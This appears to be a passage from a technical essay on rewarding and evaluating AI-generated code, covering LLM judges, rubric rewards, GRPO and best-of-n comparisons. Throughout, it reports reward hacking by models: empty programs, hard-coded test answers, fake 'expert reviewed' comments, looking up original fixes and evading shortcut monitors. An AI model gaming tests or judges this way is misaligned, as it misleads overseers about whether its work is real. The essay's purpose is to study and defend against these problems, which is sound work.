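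Meta has far more data. Adams and colleagues report that patches reviewed by RADAR were reverted at one third the rate of other patches and caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate. They acknowledge that this isn't a causal estimate. RADAR selects patches that look safe, so these should cause fewer problems whoever reviews them. The rates also cover all 535,290 patches that RADAR reviewed, although it merged only 62% of them. The efficiency gain is hard to interpret too, because they report a reduction of "over 330%" in median time to close, and a time can't fall by more than 100%.

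A fairer test would send a random half of the eligible patches to people and compare later outcomes. If human review lowered the revert rate from 1.5% to 1%, the test would need about 7,700 patches in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 patches in a day, so Meta could collect that sample quickly and then wait for reverts to appear. A small team would take years to collect that many, so it would have to rely more on audits.

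Past outcomes can also affect which changes can skip review. Meta requires each set of instructions for its coding agent to have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days and to have low revert and rejection rates. CodeRabbit applies a similar rule to its engineers. Gill told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review, but engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose that freedom until their record improves.

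## Using the evaluation as a training reward

Using an evaluation as a training reward changes which patches the model writes, while using it for reporting or routing does not. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times. Each attempt gets an advantage, which in the simplest version is its reward minus the group's average. Training then makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

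Suppose a judge gives 7 out of 10 to three equally good patches and 8 to a fourth, which differs only in a comment claiming that an expert reviewed the code. In a report, this error raises the average from 7.0 to 7.25. In training, the patch with the comment is the only one with a positive advantage, so the model learns to add such comments. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

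$$r_{\text{judge}} = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality, $B$ the judge's bias and $\epsilon$ random noise. Noise mostly cancels out over many attempts, but a bias rewards the same trick every time. Reward hacking is when training increases $B$ while the real quality stays the same or falls.

### Correctness first, then quality

A reward for quality alone can favour trivial code, as in the cases from Kadam's review where models learned to write empty programs. Adding points for correctness doesn't necessarily fix this. Let $c$ be 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 otherwise, and let $q$ be a quality score from 0 to 1. Here are two ways to combine them:

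$$R_{\text{sum}} = 0.5c + 0.5q \qquad\qquad R_{\text{gated}} = c\,(0.5 + 0.5q)$$

| Program | $c$ | $q$ | Sum | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Working but clumsy solution | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Working, clean solution | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Clumsy attempt with a 20% chance of working | 0.2 on average | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The sum ranks both working solutions above the empty file, but on a hard task the model's attempt may fail. If it succeeds 20% of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.35 on average and an empty file earns 0.50. With these numbers, the empty file has the higher average reward whenever the chance of success is below 50%. The gated reward gives the empty file nothing, so trying is always better. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) likewise recommends basing the reward on running the code where possible and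 rewarding secondary qualities only when the code is correct.

The gate is only as reliable as its tests. A program can pass by recognising the test inputs and returning stored answers, even though nobody could maintain it. Kadam cites a benchmark built to detect this, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks.

The Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen models, measured a similar problem in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). During training with test-based rewards, a monitor looked for shortcuts such as finding the original fix online, and the team lowered the reward for attempts that used them. These are averages over three benchmarks:

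| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Someone who looked only at the total would have chosen the model that cheated more. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the same monitor supplied the penalty and counted the shortcuts. If the model learned a shortcut the monitor couldn't detect, solutions that used it would count as honest passes.

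### Rewards built from rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, described how to train on written criteria in fields where no test can settle whether an answer is good. They worked on medicine and science questions, with about 20,000 prompts in each:

1. A strong model reads the question and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
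2. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, grades each answer using the rubric.
4. GRPO makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

The researchers tried two kinds of grading. In the explicit version, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. An answer that meets one essential and one optional criterion but fails one important criterion earns 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, but its rating doesn't show which criteria an answer failed.

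On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the implicit version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's rating without a rubric. However, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and this test, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers, the relative gain was smaller, at up to 7%, but is harder to attribute to the judge.

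The source of the rubrics also mattered. In a smaller experiment, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers led to a HealthBench score of 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for rubrics people wrote and 32.0% for rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers. A generic rubric used for every question did worse than rubrics specific to each question.

For code, a rubric should supplement the tests, and a solution should still have to pass the correctness gate before the rubric is applied. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which a mix of verifiable and rubric rewards outperformed either kind alone.

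### Rewarding the better of two working patches

A pass/fail reward gives every passing patch the same advantage, whether it is a focused fix or a sprawling rewrite. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that such a reward also leaves bad habits in place if the agent corrects its mistakes before finishing.

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, added a judgment of code quality to a pass/fail reward for training coding models at Xiaomi. A grading agent examines all the attempts at a task together, with access to the repository and test results. It judges the passing patches on five criteria: whether the approach suits the problem, how precisely the patch carries it out, whether the changes are minimal, whether they have side effects, and whether they follow the project's conventions. The grader can run checks,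 must cite evidence for criticism, and can declare a tie. Better patches receive a larger share of the group's positive advantage.

Suppose two of four patches pass. The average reward is 0.5, so each passing patch has an advantage of 0.5 and each failing one −0.5. If the grader gives the passing patches quality factors of 1.0 and 0.6, their advantages become 0.5 and 0.3. Multiplying both by 1.25 restores their original total, giving 0.625 and 0.375. Without this rescaling, the penalties for failing would outweigh the rewards for passing. When Dong and colleagues left it out, the agent's runs grew rapidly longer and its test results became unstable.

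In a controlled comparison, the quality ranking improved pass rates on DeepSWE in the later stages of training. The agent also needed fewer turns and less text on both DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro. These gains were measured separately from the grader's scores, so they are good evidence that the model didn't just learn to raise those scores. They don't show that the code became easier to maintain. Showing that would require maintainers' ratings or evidence from later changes to the code.

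The Qwen Team has human ratings, but they are for web pages. It first tried judges that looked at screenshots, with or without the source code. During training, the model wrote longer and longer code, which raised its scores. The team then built a judge that clicks buttons, fills in forms, and grades the page on what happens. With this judge as the reward, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

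In a separate experiment, the team had a model write four versions of each page, then trained it on the version this judge rated highest. The model's score in the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. This is some of the best evidence for a quality reward, because people judged the trained model's output. However, they judged how the pages looked and worked, and a page can look and work well even if its code is unmaintainable.

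A judge that ranks models well may still be a poor reward. In the same work, an earlier rubric judge's ranking of eight models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 to 0.91, but the judge agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. GRPO relies on comparisons between attempts at the same task, where errors don't average out as they do in a ranking of models.

### Kadam's comparison with best-of-n

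Training may not be worthwhile even if it improves a model's code, because sampling more solutions can also help. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes $n$ solutions and a program picks one. Kadam's program discards solutions that fail the public tests and, of the rest, picks the one with the lowest severity-weighted count of static-analysis warnings.

Only 70 of the 628 studies in the review measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. About three quarters of the reported results showed an improvement in the target, but 28% didn't report the effect on correctness. In one of the studies, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL, which shows how misleading a static analyser can be as the only check.

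Kadam then tested ten techniques, including best-of-n, at equal budgets of up to 16 model calls per task. The main experiment used Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two Gemma 4 models. These are some of the results for the larger Gemma model. Everything except the single attempt had a budget of four calls:

| Technique | Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity per function | Judge's rating (1–5) | Secure, working programs |
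|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 | 33.0% |
| Prompt asking for quality | 24.7 | 8.9 | 4.03 | 36.1% |
| Analyser feedback | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 | 38.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 | 38.2% |
| Best-of-n | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 | 40.1% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded code that passed its tests and had no warnings. Reinforcement learning and analyser feedback both easily beat best-of-n on warnings, but neither did clearly better on the other measures in the table. Across all the models, analyser feedback and fine-tuning consistently beat best-of-n only on issue counts computed partly with the same analysers those methods used.

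The judge rated code from analyser feedback 0.17 to 0.54 points lower than code from best-of-n across the four models, and a judge from another company agreed on three of them. The first judge rated code from analyser feedback higher than code from a single attempt on three models. Human reviewers rated analyser feedback 0.14 points below best-of-n and reinforcement learning 0.07 points above best-of-n, but both differences are within the margin of error of about 0.26.

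Best-of-n also optimises against a score, and it has the same weakness. As Kadam drew more samples, the number of warnings kept falling, but both Gemma models solved fewer problems on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests.

In a second experiment, Kadam compared 66 published techniques on the larger Gemma model. Fifty-one did better than a single attempt on every measure of their target. But only one, CodeChain, beat best-of-n on its main measure by more than the 95% margin of error, while 22 did worse and 43 showed no clear difference. About two of the 66 would be expected to beat best-of-n by that margin by chance.

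The result is a strong reason not to compare a technique only with a single attempt, but the comparison was a little unfair to the 15 readability techniques because the main measure was a Pylint score and best-of-n used Pylint's warnings to choose its solutions. A readability technique could produce code that people prefer and still score lower than best-of-n.

The study has other limits. Kadam is its only author, and a language model screened the papers and extracted the data under his review. An engineer who independently repeated part of the extraction disagreed with the original on about 21% of the entries recording whether a result had improved. Kadam also couldn't obtain 687 of the 1,777 papers he wanted to read in full. The human raters were Kadam and his colleagues, and Claude Opus 5.5 was both a judge and one of the models being judged.

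The main experiment used only four models and mostly short Python tasks. Kadam fine-tuned only the two Gemma models, in runs lasting several hours to a few days. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a large company can achieve by training for weeks on whole repositories. Such a company could still use the same method, comparing its trained model with best-of-n from the original model on a measure that neither optimises.

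### Cognition's models and benchmark

Cognition both trains coding models and runs FrontierCode, and the two overlap. Pan and colleagues write that Cognition has been refining its principles of good software engineering in FrontierCode and "now in training, with SWE-1.7", the model before SWE-2.

For SWE-2, Cognition published the form of the reward:

$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

$S$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, $C$ is its cost, and $\lambda_e$ sets the penalty for cost at each level of reasoning effort. The formula has no graded term for quality, which can therefore affect the reward only through the definition of success. If that definition ignores documentation, the cost penalty discourages the model from writing any. For example, a fix without documentation and with a penalty of 0.10 would earn 0.90, while a documented fix with a penalty of 0.15 would earn 0.85. Cognition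 also tripled the number of training environments and used earlier versions of SWE-2 to find and fix weaknesses in the programs that check success.

Cognition attributes SWE-2.1's improvement to a wider range of tasks, including science and cybersecurity, and to better control over the length of runs, which made longer training possible. SWE-2.1 scored 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 24.1% for SWE-2. Both models started from Kimi K3, so a better base model can't explain the difference, and 17 points is probably too much to be chance. SWE-2.1 also improved on benchmarks from other organisations, from 24.2% to 50.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and from 63.7% to 71.0% on SWE-Atlas QA, so it would be hard to attribute all of the improvement to learning FrontierCode's preferences.

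But the rise doesn't show how much code quality improved. A patch that fails any blocking criterion gets zero on FrontierCode, so a model that solves more tasks will score higher even if its style never changes. Across the 13 models in Kadam's wider comparison, FrontierCode scores had a correlation of 0.91 with DeepSWE pass rates. For the frontier models, the penalty for poor quality was only about 1 to 8 points. If the penalty is similarly small for Cognition's models, most of the 17-point rise came from passing more blocking criteria.

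Cognition could separate the two by publishing results for each axis, or by comparing the quality of the two models' patches on tasks that both solve. Cognition reports steady improvement on held-out tasks during training, which is evidence against memorisation. But those tasks are graded by the same principles, so improvement on them can't show whether the principles miss something.

### Held-out measures

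A held-out measure must not share the weaknesses that a model might exploit in the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medicine and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three frontier models then graded the answers against the same rubrics. The weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. In medicine, the share of the weak judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

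In Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Rubrics*, a lightweight model applied rubrics nearly as well as a frontier model when choosing among finished patches. Using a lightweight judge could save money, but that result doesn't make it a safe training reward, because a model in training will produce more of whatever the judge wrongly credits. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, about a third of the wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. Splitting such criteria before training is an easy precaution, and *RubricArmor* (2026) presents a method for repairing defective rubrics at that stage.

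The second held-out measure removed the rubric. Even when the model had been trained with the strong judge, frontier judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A stronger judge using the same rubric wouldn't have revealed this. For code, the equivalent is to ask maintainers, without showing them the criteria, whether they would merge a patch.

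Another option is to measure how much harder the code makes later work. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) uses pairs of pull requests in which the second builds on the first, so the code from the first task affects performance on the second. It found that standard maintainability metrics generally didn't explain the differences between agent and human code. Follow-up tasks are therefore a useful check on a reward that includes those metrics, as long as the tasks aren't used in training.

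### Fresh human labels

The evaluator needs new reviewer verdicts on the trained model's patches, because verdicts on the original model's patches can't show how the judge handles tricks the model learned during training. Ideally, reviewers see a mix of patches from both models without knowing which model wrote each one.

*The Verification Horizon* describes an automated version of this, in which a reviewing agent regularly reads recent attempts, especially those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and adds new shortcuts to the monitor's list. This should catch more than a fixed list, but people still need to review a random sample because the agent may miss the same things as the judge.

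Users' comments are another source of human judgement. The Qwen Team had a model classify 535,737 exchanges between engineers and a coding assistant. After the opening requests, 20.0% of users' replies were negative, 3.5% positive and the rest neutral. Training on this feedback raised the score on one private benchmark by 13.3 points. But more than three quarters of the complaints were about faulty execution or misunderstood requests. Users rarely have reason to comment on poor structure until someone has to change the code, so their feedback can't replace maintainers' reviews.

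### Rotating the criteria

A fixed rubric gives the model a stable target to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. It scored all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so comparisons among them stayed fair. A model can still learn a trick that satisfies one criterion, but the trick no longer earns reward at every step.

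In the science experiment with the largest model, a stronger judge's score peaked and then fell by 21.5 points with the full rubric. Rotating the criteria so that half were missing at each step reduced the fall to 16.4 points. In medicine the gains were smaller, and the smallest model gained nothing from removing half the criteria. Yang and colleagues improved the results further by removing similar criteria together, so that a near-copy of a missing criterion couldn't keep rewarding the same trick.

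These experiments didn't involve code. A team trying this with patches should rotate only the quality criteria and always run the correctness tests, since leaving out a test could reward a broken patch.

### When to stop

The training reward is a bad guide to when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with the weak judge, the model's HealthBench results peaked at step 200. By step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain, but the judge's score was still rising. The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They measured the gap between how likely the model was to give the same answers with and without the rubric in its prompt, and this gap stopped closing within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

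The evidence supports stopping training when a strong independent judge disagrees with the reward. Human ratings should be a better signal, but no experiment here used them to decide when to stop. If reviewers rate 200 patches at each of two checkpoints and accept about 42% overall, a difference in acceptance rate of less than about 10 percentage points could be due to chance.

A practical plan is to run the independent judge often and ask people to review patches at a few checkpoints and whenever the judge's score falls while the reward rises. The team should save every checkpoint, because the best version of the model may be hundreds of steps old by the time a decline is clear.
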